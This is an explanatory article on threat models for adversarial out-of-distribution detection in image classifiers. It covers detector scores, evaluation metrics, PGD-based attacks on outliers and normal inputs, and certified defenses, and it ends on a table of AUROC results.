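# Threat models for adversarial out-of-distribution detection

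## How outlier detectors work and what a threat model specifies

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data a classifier learned from. An ordinary classifier gives every input one of a fixed list of labels, even when none of them fits. In adversarial out-of-distribution detection, an opponent alters the input, usually too slightly for a person to see, to make the detector decide wrongly. A detector's performance depends heavily on what one assumes this opponent wants, knows and can do. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model.

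A car's road-sign classifier, trained on photographs of stop signs, speed limits and other signs, might be shown a mailbox. It has no label for mailboxes or for "something else", so it returns whichever sign fits best, perhaps a stop sign, and the car brakes. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also introduces the problem with a stop sign and a mailbox. The classifier's confidence is a poor warning by itself. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

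A normal input is of a kind the classifier learned to label, while an outlier usually belongs to none of its classes. For each input, the detector either accepts it as normal and lets the classifier's label stand, or rejects it, which can summon a human or put the system into a safe state. With a traffic-sign classifier, for example, the detector can miss an outlier by accepting a mailbox, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a real stop sign.

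Whether something is an outlier depends on the classifier, so researchers can easily build tests by training on one public dataset and taking outliers from another. They often use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, as the normal data and SVHN, a set of house numbers that look nothing like those photographs, as the outliers. CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred other classes, supplies near-outliers, which are harder to detect. For example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks.

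### Scores and thresholds

The detectors in this literature mostly work by reducing the input to a single number, the score, and accepting the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A high score means "looks normal". (Some authors use the opposite sign, and one has to flip it before comparing.)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the road-sign classifier has three classes, stop, yield and speed limit, and a photograph of a stop sign produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The score is the largest of these, 0.936.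 If the mailbox produces the logits 1, 0.6 and 0.2, its probabilities are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and its score is 0.47. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the stop sign and rejects the mailbox.

This score ignores the overall level of the logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A mailbox with logits of 3, 0 and −1 would also score 0.936. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses an energy score that keeps the overall level by taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which gives 4.07 for the stop sign and 3.07 for this second mailbox. The paper compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number. Their softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores (with the sign flipped) were 11.19 and 7.11.

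Two other common scores are ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant and nudges every input slightly in the direction that raises its softmax score, because normal inputs tend to gain more from the nudge than outliers do. An attacker nudges only outliers, in the same way but by a larger amount. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far the network's internal features for an input lie from the nearest class average, after allowing for how the features normally vary together.

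All of these work on a finished classifier, whereas outlier exposure changes the training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich show the network a large collection of sample outliers alongside the normal data. They keep the usual penalty for mislabelling a normal input and add another for any sample outlier on which the probabilities depart from uniform. The added penalty is weighted by one half in the image experiments. For the three-class classifier, the target on a sample outlier would be one third for each sign. They kept the training outliers separate from the test ones to check whether the network had learned to recognise more than the outliers in the collection. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as sample outliers also got better at flagging emojis and street-view letters.

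### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random outlier. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector ranks outliers as more normal than normal inputs, which seldom happens by accident but can happen under attack. AUROC needs no threshold. FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

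FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently, because FPR95 measures performance at one threshold and AUROC measures it across all thresholds. When Liu and colleagues compared their energy score with softmax on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the energy score improved FPR95 from 48% to 36% but slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.919 to 0.910.

Attacking the normal inputs can raise FPR95 even if the outliers are unchanged. If the evaluator resets the threshold so that 95% of the *attacked* normal inputs still pass, the threshold has to drop, which lets more outliers through. A high FPR95 under attack can therefore result from attacks on the normal inputs, the outliers or both.

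Readers comparing papers should check which class each paper calls "positive". Liang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, treat normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is a missed outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm, and their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. They report that outlier exposure cut this from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, but these figures are not comparable with an FPR95 from Liang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of outliers rejected, so their 90.9% corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1% with normal inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is flipped. In the CIFAR-10 case, AUROC was 0.893 before outlier exposure and 0.978 after it.

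### Perturbations and PGD

An attacker tries to change the score by adding a small positive or negative amount to each pixel value. Together these changes are called a perturbation. They are usually limited by an L-infinity budget, epsilon, which is the most that any one pixel value may change, though all of them may change at once. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Budgets in this literature range from 1/255 to 0.3, the largest being for handwritten digits, and researchers disagree about which are reasonable.

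One step of brightness can matter because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32, in three colours), and the attacker can push every one of them in whichever direction helps. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the attacker could shift it by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when there are thousands of weights. Networks are not linear, but the same reasoning largely applies to small changes.

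Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find a good perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the benchmark attack on classifiers. Against a detector, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the score.
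3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step. In an outlier attack the step goes the way that raises the score; in an inlier attack it goes the other way.
4. Pull back any pixel value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times or more.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.500, the budget is 0.010, the step is 0.004 and, for simplicity, the attack starts from the original image. Three upward steps take the pixel to 0.504, 0.508 and 0.512, and the projection brings the last value back to 0.510. The pixel stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step equal to the full budget.

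In practice, the attacker often optimizes a substitute that is easier to work with than the detector's score. To attack softmax-based detectors, Chen and colleagues perturb normal inputs so that the predicted probabilities move towards being equal across all classes, and perturb outliers so that the prediction moves towards a single confident class. They use ten steps of size 1/255.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the damage the worst perturbation can do, because it may not find that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The similar losses are decent evidence that PGD can be trusted on classifiers, though they concede that isolated worse points may exist. Applying the conclusion to a detector's score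 takes a further assumption. A detector can also have gradients that don't guide the attack toward harmful perturbations, in which case PGD fails even though those perturbations exist.

### What a threat model states

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual account, in which a threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards agency's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by these and other criteria. Researchers state these assumptions partly so that their claims can be tested. If no attacker is specified, the claim that a detector is "robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who may replace the whole image can always succeed. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may be informative, but under Carlini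 and colleagues' rule it does not refute a claim of robustness within those limits.

In ordinary adversarial research, the attacker's goal is a wrong label. A detector makes other goals possible. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish attacks that get an outlier accepted, attacks that get a normal input rejected, and attacks that target only the classifier. In a combined attack, the attacker seeks both a particular label and acceptance.

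The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the complete model and its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker cannot see inside the model and may have only a limited number of queries. The PGD procedure above is white-box because it needs gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access by default, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They put little value on evaluations in which the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists. For a detector, this means the attack should target the detector's score. Showing that the detector survives a standard attack on the classifier would tell us very little.

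Capability is the set of changes the attacker may make, typically those within an L-infinity budget. The usual justification for a small budget is that small changes don't alter the true class, so any change in the output must be a mistake. Chen and colleagues extend this to detection by assuming that a slightly altered mailbox is still a mailbox, and so still an outlier. Smallness isn't always the right condition. In Carlini and colleagues' example of malware detection, the altered program has to keep working as malware, but the number of bytes changed doesn't matter. They regard limits of the L-infinity kind as a poor match for real attackers, but defend them because a system that fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

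A threat model for outlier detection needs to state the starting input separately. In most work on adversarial examples, this is a test image from one of the known classes and is rarely discussed. An attack on a detector may start from either a normal input or an outlier, and the kind of outlier affects how hard the attack is. If the known classes include vehicles, for example, a pickup truck is easier to pass off as normal than a house number. Evaluations generally draw the starting outlier at random from a test set, but a real attacker could search for an easy one.

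### The worst-case detection error

Chen and colleagues put most of this into one formula. Let *P* be the distribution of normal inputs, *Q* that of outliers, and *G* the detector, with *G* = 1 for "accept" and *G* = 0 for "reject". Let Ω(*x*) be the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to an input *x*. The worst-case detection error is

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\max_{\delta\in\Omega(x)}\mathbf{1}[G(x+\delta)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\max_{\delta\in\Omega(x)}\mathbf{1}[G(x+\delta)=1]\Big)$$

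The bold **1** equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so each maximum equals one if at least one allowed change would fool the detector on that input. The left-hand term is the share of normal inputs that an attacker could make the detector reject, the right-hand term is the share of outliers that an attacker could make it accept, and *L* is half their sum.

Suppose a detector rejects 5% of normal inputs and accepts 15% of outliers when there is no attacker, for an average error of 10%. Now suppose the detector and its threshold stay the same, but an attacker can get 85% of outliers accepted. The average error rises to 45%. If the attacker can also get 65% of normal inputs rejected, it rises to 75%.

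An error of 50% is a useful reference point, because a detector that rejects everything scores exactly that and no attack can make it worse. Papers calculate detection error differently, however. In their results, Chen and colleagues report the smallest error over all possible thresholds, which cannot exceed 50% because one of those thresholds rejects everything. Liang and colleagues report the error at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, which can reach 52.5%. Using a factor of one half also means treating outliers as being as common as normal inputs, and a missed outlier as exactly as bad as a false alarm.

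Different choices of Ω in this formula give the main threat models, provided Ω can differ between normal inputs and outliers. If Ω contains only "no change" for one type of input, the maximisation for that type drops out. If both maximisations drop out, *L* is the ordinary detection error. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, keep only the maximisation over outliers and consider the highest confidence an attacker can reach within an L-infinity budget. Chen and colleagues keep both, with the same budget for each. Those who think small-change limits are unsuitable for outliers would use a larger Ω for them. A combined attack requires changing the formula itself, because the attacker also cares about the label and *G* records only acceptance or rejection.

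Enlarging either set can raise *L* but never lower it, so a result under a narrow threat model gives at best a lower bound on *L* under a wider one. The ranking of detectors may also change. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests score-raising and score-lowering attacks separately. It reports that ODIN and PRO, a newer detector that nudges inputs in the opposite direction from ODIN, each withstand one direction of attack but remain vulnerable to the other.

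## The view that the threat is an outlier altered to look normal

On the simplest view of the threat, an attacker alters an outlier until the detector accepts it, while normal inputs arrive unaltered. The formula for worst-case detection error therefore keeps the maximisation over outliers and drops the one over normal inputs. It still includes false alarms, but only at the rate they occur on unaltered normal inputs.

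### Why attack only the outliers

The argument for this view starts from the detector's purpose, which is to keep a system from acting on meaningless labels. If the detector accepts a mailbox that the classifier has labeled a stop sign, the car brakes for a mailbox. If it wrongly rejects a real stop sign, the system at least has a warning that the classifier can't be relied on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) suggests that a car could then turn to its other sensors, and that a medical system could ask a doctor to check the diagnosis. An attacker who wants to cause a particular wrong action therefore needs the detector to accept the input, and usually gains little if it rejects it.

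Someone who puts up an odd sign or sends malicious network traffic controls that input, but normal inputs mostly come from other people. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, therefore perturbs the records of 15,000 malicious connections and mixes them with 15,000 unaltered benign ones, since a real attacker would not be altering the benign ones. The task is closer to ordinary classification than to outlier detection, but the attacker is in the same position. The study also notes that a model that labels everything an attack would look perfectly robust. A one-sided evaluation therefore has to count false alarms on unaltered normal inputs as well, which AUROC does automatically.

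Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, argue explicitly for leaving normal inputs unattacked. They reason that an outlier is so far in meaning from the training classes that no imperceptible change should turn it into a normal input. An altered normal input is more ambiguous. The image is still normal if the change resembles camera noise, but other changes are so untypical that a detector should arguably treat the result as an outlier. They add that robustness around normal inputs lowers accuracy on unaltered ones, which discourages people from using such methods.

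The point about accuracy is a reason not to build a certain defence, but it is irrelevant to whether anybody would attack normal inputs. Meinke and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a robustly trained classifier where robustness to such attacks is wanted. Their point about ambiguity is more interesting, but it works best for outliers that are clearly different from normal inputs, which near-outliers are not.

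### What the attacker maximises

The usual objective is to make the classifier as confident as possible, in any class at all. For an outlier *x* and a budget ε, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k}\;p_k(x')$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the softmax probability of class *k*. The inner maximum is the maximum softmax probability, so the attacker is directly raising the score that the detector thresholds. Bitterwolf and colleagues evaluate their detectors in this way. The mailbox that scored 0.47 has to get above 0.8 to pass the earlier threshold, and it makes no difference whether it passes as a stop sign or a yield sign.

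Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, give the attacker a more demanding aim, which is to make the classifier assign an outlier to a chosen class *T*. They define an out-of-distribution adversarial example as an outlier perturbed for this purpose. The outlier comes from a different distribution than the training data, and its own label, if it has one, is not among the classifier's. An unaltered outlier is of little use to this attacker because the classifier's confidence in it is usually low, so a detector will probably catch it, and because the attacker can't choose which class it is assigned.

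To reach *T*, the attacker can run PGD on the cross-entropy loss, −log *p<sub>T</sub>*, which falls towards zero as the probability of *T* approaches one. Sehwag and colleagues also use a loss on the logits *z*:

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq T} z_i - z_T,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

Minimising this raises the target's logit relative to the others until it exceeds each of them by κ. In a three-class road-sign classifier, a margin of 3 gives the target a probability of at least 0.91.

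An attack that reaches the chosen class with high confidence also fools a softmax detector, which accepts inputs whose highest class probability is high. But an attack can fool the detector without reaching the chosen class, as when an attacker who wanted a speed limit sign gets an outlier accepted as a yield sign. Success rates for the two objectives are therefore not comparable, and targeted rates will tend to be lower.

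### Attacks on existing detectors and robust classifiers

Sehwag and colleagues attacked 11 networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a large photograph collection). Their outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks were images from ImageNet and VOC12 (another photograph collection), 10,000 photographs from the internet, handwritten digits and Gaussian noise. They also ran attacks outside the laboratory, on a road-sign recogniser and a commercial content-moderation service.

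The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results in per cent. ODIN's threshold accepts 95% of normal images, so the share of outliers missed is an FPR95. The last two columns are for a classifier with no detector. It was adversarially trained, which means it learned to label training images correctly after PGD had perturbed them. An attack on this classifier succeeds only if it assigns the image to the target class, which is either random or the one it had rated least likely.

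| Starting images | ODIN: missed at 8/255 | ODIN: missed at 16/255 | Robust classifier: random target, 8/255 | Robust classifier: least likely target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (normal) | – | – | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| VOC12 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
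| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 87.9 | 7.1 |

Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers from every source. At 16/255 it caught almost none of the perturbed photographs and digits. It did better on perturbed noise, but only with the DenseNet used in the table. When Sehwag and colleagues ran ODIN on a wide residual network, it missed close to 100% of the perturbed noise images. The low figures for noise therefore reflect one network and shouldn't be taken as a strength of ODIN.

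A second detector, trained to spread its probabilities evenly on synthetic outliers, seemed to do better, missing at most 47.5% of the attacked images at a perturbation limit of 16/255. But the miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit. An attacker with no limit could replace the outlier with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so PGD was clearly failing to find attacks that existed. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that uninformative gradients were the cause. The 47.5% is best read as a lower bound on the miss rate an attacker could achieve.

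The results for the robust classifier are more mixed than the main comparison of 22.9% with 87.9% suggests. Compared with normal images, photographs from outside the training classes reached a random target about twice as often, noise almost four times as often, and digits much less often. When the target was the least likely class, most of the advantage over normal images disappeared, and ImageNet photographs did no better than normal images. These figures also count only the predicted label, not the classifier's confidence in it. The noise images that reached their target had a mean confidence of 0.86, against 0.93 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of them.

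The evidence from classifiers of handwritten digits is clearer. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the attack made an adversarially trained digit classifier assign a randomly chosen target class to 1.5% of digits and 97.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs. When the target was the least likely class, the attack still succeeded on 95.3% of the photographs.

### Why robustness around normal data does not carry over

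Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{\delta\in\Omega(x)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where ℓ is the penalty for giving *x* + δ a label other than the correct one, *y*. The expectation runs over normal inputs only. The training lowers the worst-case penalty in a small box around each training image, and this helps at test time because the test images come from the same distribution and land in similar places. A noise image lies somewhere else entirely. Nothing in the formula constrains the network's output there, or in the box around it. As Sehwag and colleagues put it, the attacker has changed the starting point, and the defence made no allowance for that.

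Mathematical guarantees have the same gap. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose training yields a provable limit on how often a perturbation of up to 0.1 can change its answers. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of digits and 72.1% of ImageNet photographs. The proof was still correct, but it covers only small perturbations of digits.

Adding outliers to the training set isn't enough to extend the formula to them, because an outlier has no correct label *y*, so somebody first has to decide what the network should output. Sehwag and colleagues added an eleventh "background" class to CIFAR-10 and trained the network to put perturbed outliers in it. With 5,000 ImageNet pictures as training outliers, the attack's success rate with ImageNet outliers fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 instead reduced it to 15.8%, so some of the robustness transferred between sources. Ordinary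 accuracy fell by at most 1% with one source of outliers and 3.1% with four. They also perturbed the normal images in training, so the defence wasn't purely one-sided.

*HALO* (2025) makes a similar point with a two-dimensional toy problem in which two normal classes are in the middle and outliers occupy two of the corners. A perfectly robust solution exists, but the example suggests that adversarial training for classification alone is not enough to find it. *HALO* concludes that training needs attacks on both normal inputs and outliers.

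### Training against the outlier attack

Hein and colleagues instead asked for equal probabilities on every class. Their concern began with ordinary overconfidence. Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. If one multiplies an input by an ever larger number, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the multiplier. A gap of 1 between two classes gives the leading one a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% in this way from almost every starting point. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, but they still concluded that thresholding the output of an ordinary network would not be enough and that the training had to change.

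Their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on unaltered normal images. In the second, *Z* is a noise image, and the inner part is the outlier attack described above. At each training step, a 40-step PGD attack searches for the most confidently classified point within 0.3 of the noise image, and training then lowers the network's confidence there. Half of every batch is noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. A simpler variant, CEDA, lowers confidence only at the noise image itself.

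Comparing CEDA with ACET gives good evidence that the inner maximisation matters. On CIFAR-10, both separated unaltered noise from normal images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When Hein and colleagues attacked the noise with 200 steps of PGD, CEDA's AUROC fell to 0.032, slightly below an ordinary network's 0.035, while ACET's stayed at 0.999. The test error was 8.4% with ACET and 8.9% with ordinary training, so this kind of robustness did not seem to reduce accuracy. But they attacked only the type of noise they had trained on. For unaltered CIFAR-100 images, which are near-outliers, ACET brought no improvement (0.852 against 0.856).

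Bitterwolf and colleagues extended the same threat model to real images and replaced the search with a guarantee. Their method, GOOD, computes an upper bound on the classifier's confidence anywhere in the box around an outlier, and training lowers that bound. In one example, they gave a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee to CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have no class for apes. A network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence in the original photograph but became overconfident once the attacker changed the pixel values by up to 0.01. Under any change of that size, the GOOD network's confidence in every class is guaranteed to stay below 22.7%. With ten classes, the highest class confidence cannot be lower than 10%.

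The chimpanzee example makes GOOD look more robust than it was across the CIFAR-100 test images. On those images, the attack cut the AUROC of outlier exposure from 0.924 to 0.110. It cut the AUROC of the same GOOD network from 0.856 to 0.482, slightly worse than chance, and the guaranteed AUROC was 0.423. This network was trained with the worst-case penalty on only the easiest 80% of the training outliers. The guarantees are much stronger when the outliers are easier to tell apart from the normal data. With house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, a GOOD network had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 at a budget of 0.03.

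GOOD also supports the practical argument for one-sidedness. Its CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 90.1%, which Bitterwolf and colleagues compare with 71.2% for an earlier classifier that used the same bounding technique around normal images, at a budget of 2/255. A network can apparently give almost constant outputs near outliers and still draw sharp distinctions among normal images, whereas robustness around normal images directly interferes with those distinctions.

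Flatness makes the attack hard to evaluate, though. A network that has learned to give the same output everywhere near an outlier may have gradients of exactly zero, which give PGD no direction to follow. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points, including a reduced-contrast version of the image, and added a gradient-free attack. With house numbers as outliers for CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.01, these attacks lowered ACET's AUROC from 0.993 to 0.046. Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 0.880 for ACET under attack on the same datasets. Meinke and colleagues had retrained ACET with a different architecture and different training outliers, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole gap. They also found that ACET's training is erratic and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

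Their own method, ProoD, keeps the classifier and the guarantee apart. A small separate network estimates the probability *q* that an input is normal, and the final probabilities are

$$p_k(x)=q(x)\,c_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is the ordinary classifier's probability for class *k* and *K* is the number of classes. If *q* cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere in the box around an outlier, then with ten classes no final probability can exceed 0.28, however badly the attacker has corrupted the classifier. Only the small network needs a certificate, and it needs one only around outliers.

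The evaluation is one-sided in the same way. For a score *s*, the worst-case AUROC is

$$\Pr_{x\sim P,\;z\sim Q}\Big[\,s(x)>\max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s(z')\Big]$$

so each normal input *x* keeps its ordinary score and competes with the best that an attacker can do for the outlier *z*. On house numbers, ProoD's AUROC was 0.983 without an attack and 0.541 under attack, with a guarantee of 0.533. Its accuracy was 95.0%, against 94.9% for outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100 outliers the guarantee was 0.461, and Meinke and colleagues concede that no existing method, including theirs, could guarantee a useful FPR95 under attack. Restricting the attacker to outliers makes the problem easier, but in 2021 it was still far from solved, even at a budget of 0.01.

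### The one-sided model in recent work

Researchers still use this threat model, most naturally when the outlier belongs to the attacker. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who must get malicious traffic past an anomaly detector while keeping it harmful. The attacker knows what type of model the detector is and can train a stand-in to practise on. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep adapting after deployment. Its attacker sees the detector's code but controls only the outliers, and moves each one up to nine tenths of the way towards its nearest normal neighbour in the network's feature space, a much larger change than a small pixel budget would permit.

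*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) continues the line of work in image classification that began with ACET. It trains a classifier to give low confidence on synthetic images that blend features of different classes, and tests it on attacked noise, among other things. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence in attacked noise was 26% for the new method, 99% for an ordinary network and 10% for ACET. On unaltered images of house numbers, it was 13% for the new method and 82% for ACET. Training directly against the attack still seems to protect better against it, at least on the noise for which ACET was designed.

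Some of this work goes further and treats an altered normal input as something the detector should reject. Hein and colleagues had already suggested that such images lie off the normal distribution, and they counted ACET's lower confidence in them as a benefit. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a guarantee. Its detector rejects an input whose internal features lie unusually far from the training examples of its predicted class. Atienza and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the detector will probably reject an image that a perturbation has pushed into the wrong class, unless the perturbation exceeds a certain size. Rejection is the right outcome if the alternative is a wrong label. But they also observe that a human expert would see the altered image as a typical member of its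 original class, and their guarantee doesn't protect against someone who alters a stop sign purely to have it rejected.

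## The view that false alarms on altered normal inputs count equally

Chen and colleagues argue that altering a stop sign so that the detector rejects it can be as dangerous as passing off a mailbox as a stop sign, because the car loses the label that would have made it brake. They believe they were the first to study these attacks on normal inputs, which are called inlier attacks. They want evaluations to alter both normal and out-of-distribution inputs to make the detector misclassify them.

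### Whether a false alarm is harmless

Supporters of the one-sided view can object that a rejection only triggers a fallback. If the fallback works, an attacker who forces false alarms causes a delay and perhaps some annoyance.

The reply is that some systems have no safe fallback. In Chen and colleagues' example, the car rejects the stop sign and then fails to take the correct action. A car that disregards the sign keeps driving when it should stop, and a human operator may not have time to step in before the junction. A stop sign also stands in public, where a stranger can reach it, so the earlier point that normal inputs mostly come from other people is weaker for road signs than for network traffic.

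This argument is reasonable, but it rests on one hypothetical car, and a car with a map or a second sensor might well stop anyway. The example also shows only that both errors *can* be severe. Chen and colleagues count them equally by using a factor of one half in the formula for worst-case detection error, and they do not defend that factor separately.

Counting these rejections as errors also assumes that an altered stop sign is still a normal input, whereas Hein and colleagues saw low confidence in such images as a benefit. Chen and colleagues assume that a small enough change does not affect whether an input is normal or an outlier, and they support this with one experiment. They altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to fool the classifier, then passed them to nine detectors whose thresholds accepted 95% of normal images. The detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the altered images,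 not far above the 5% of unaltered images they reject. Chen and colleagues conclude that the altered images are closer to normal inputs than to outliers. The evidence is weak, since several of the same detectors also accept almost every attacked outlier. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) agrees with them and criticises earlier work for unnecessarily treating adversarial samples as outliers.

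### One step of the attack in each direction

For detectors based on softmax, the attacker minimises one of two losses, depending on where the input comes from. With *K* classes and probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*, they are

$$\ell_{\text{normal}}(x')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'),\qquad \ell_{\text{outlier}}(x')=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x')\log p_k(x')$$

The left-hand loss is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, which gives the lowest possible score. The right-hand loss is the entropy of the prediction. It is smallest when one class has all the probability, which gives the highest possible score.

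The stop sign from the earlier three-class example has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for stop, yield and speed limit, and a score of 0.936. The derivative of the left-hand loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus one third, which gives 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32. To reduce the loss, the attacker should lower the stop logit and raise the other two.

The attacker can only change pixels, though. Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the stop logit and lowers the others. The attacker darkens that pixel by one step and moves every other pixel value in whichever direction reduces the loss. If these changes together bring the logits to 2.5, 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the loss falls from 2.40 to 1.27 (its minimum is 1.10). The score is now 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 rejects a real stop sign.

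The mailbox has logits of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and a score of 0.47. The derivatives of its entropy with respect to these logits are −0.14, 0.03 and 0.11, so the attacker wants to lower the entropy by raising the stop logit and lowering the other two. If the same pixel has the same effect here, the attacker now brightens it. Suppose the step changes the logits to 2.5, −0.4 and −0.8. The probabilities become 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, the entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.35, and the detector accepts the mailbox. The step favoured "stop" because it was already slightly ahead, although the attacker never chose a class.

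Chen and colleagues take ten steps, each as large as their whole budget of 1/255, so any pixel value that moves in the same direction twice reaches its limit. Later steps matter only for pixels whose gradient changes sign. For the Mahalanobis score, which does not use softmax, they attack the detector's own estimate of the probability that the input is normal.

### What the attack does to existing detectors

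Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, as normal data. For each, they averaged results over six outlier datasets. A set of textures and four versions of scene photographs served as outliers for all three. The sixth outlier dataset was house numbers for the two CIFAR datasets and CIFAR-10 for the traffic signs. They attacked both normal inputs and outliers, with a budget of 1/255. The table gives AUROC before and after the attack.

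| Detector | GTSRB: clean | GTSRB: attacked | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.985 | 0.733 | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.836 | 0.210 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.983 | 0.705 | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.709 | 0.179 |
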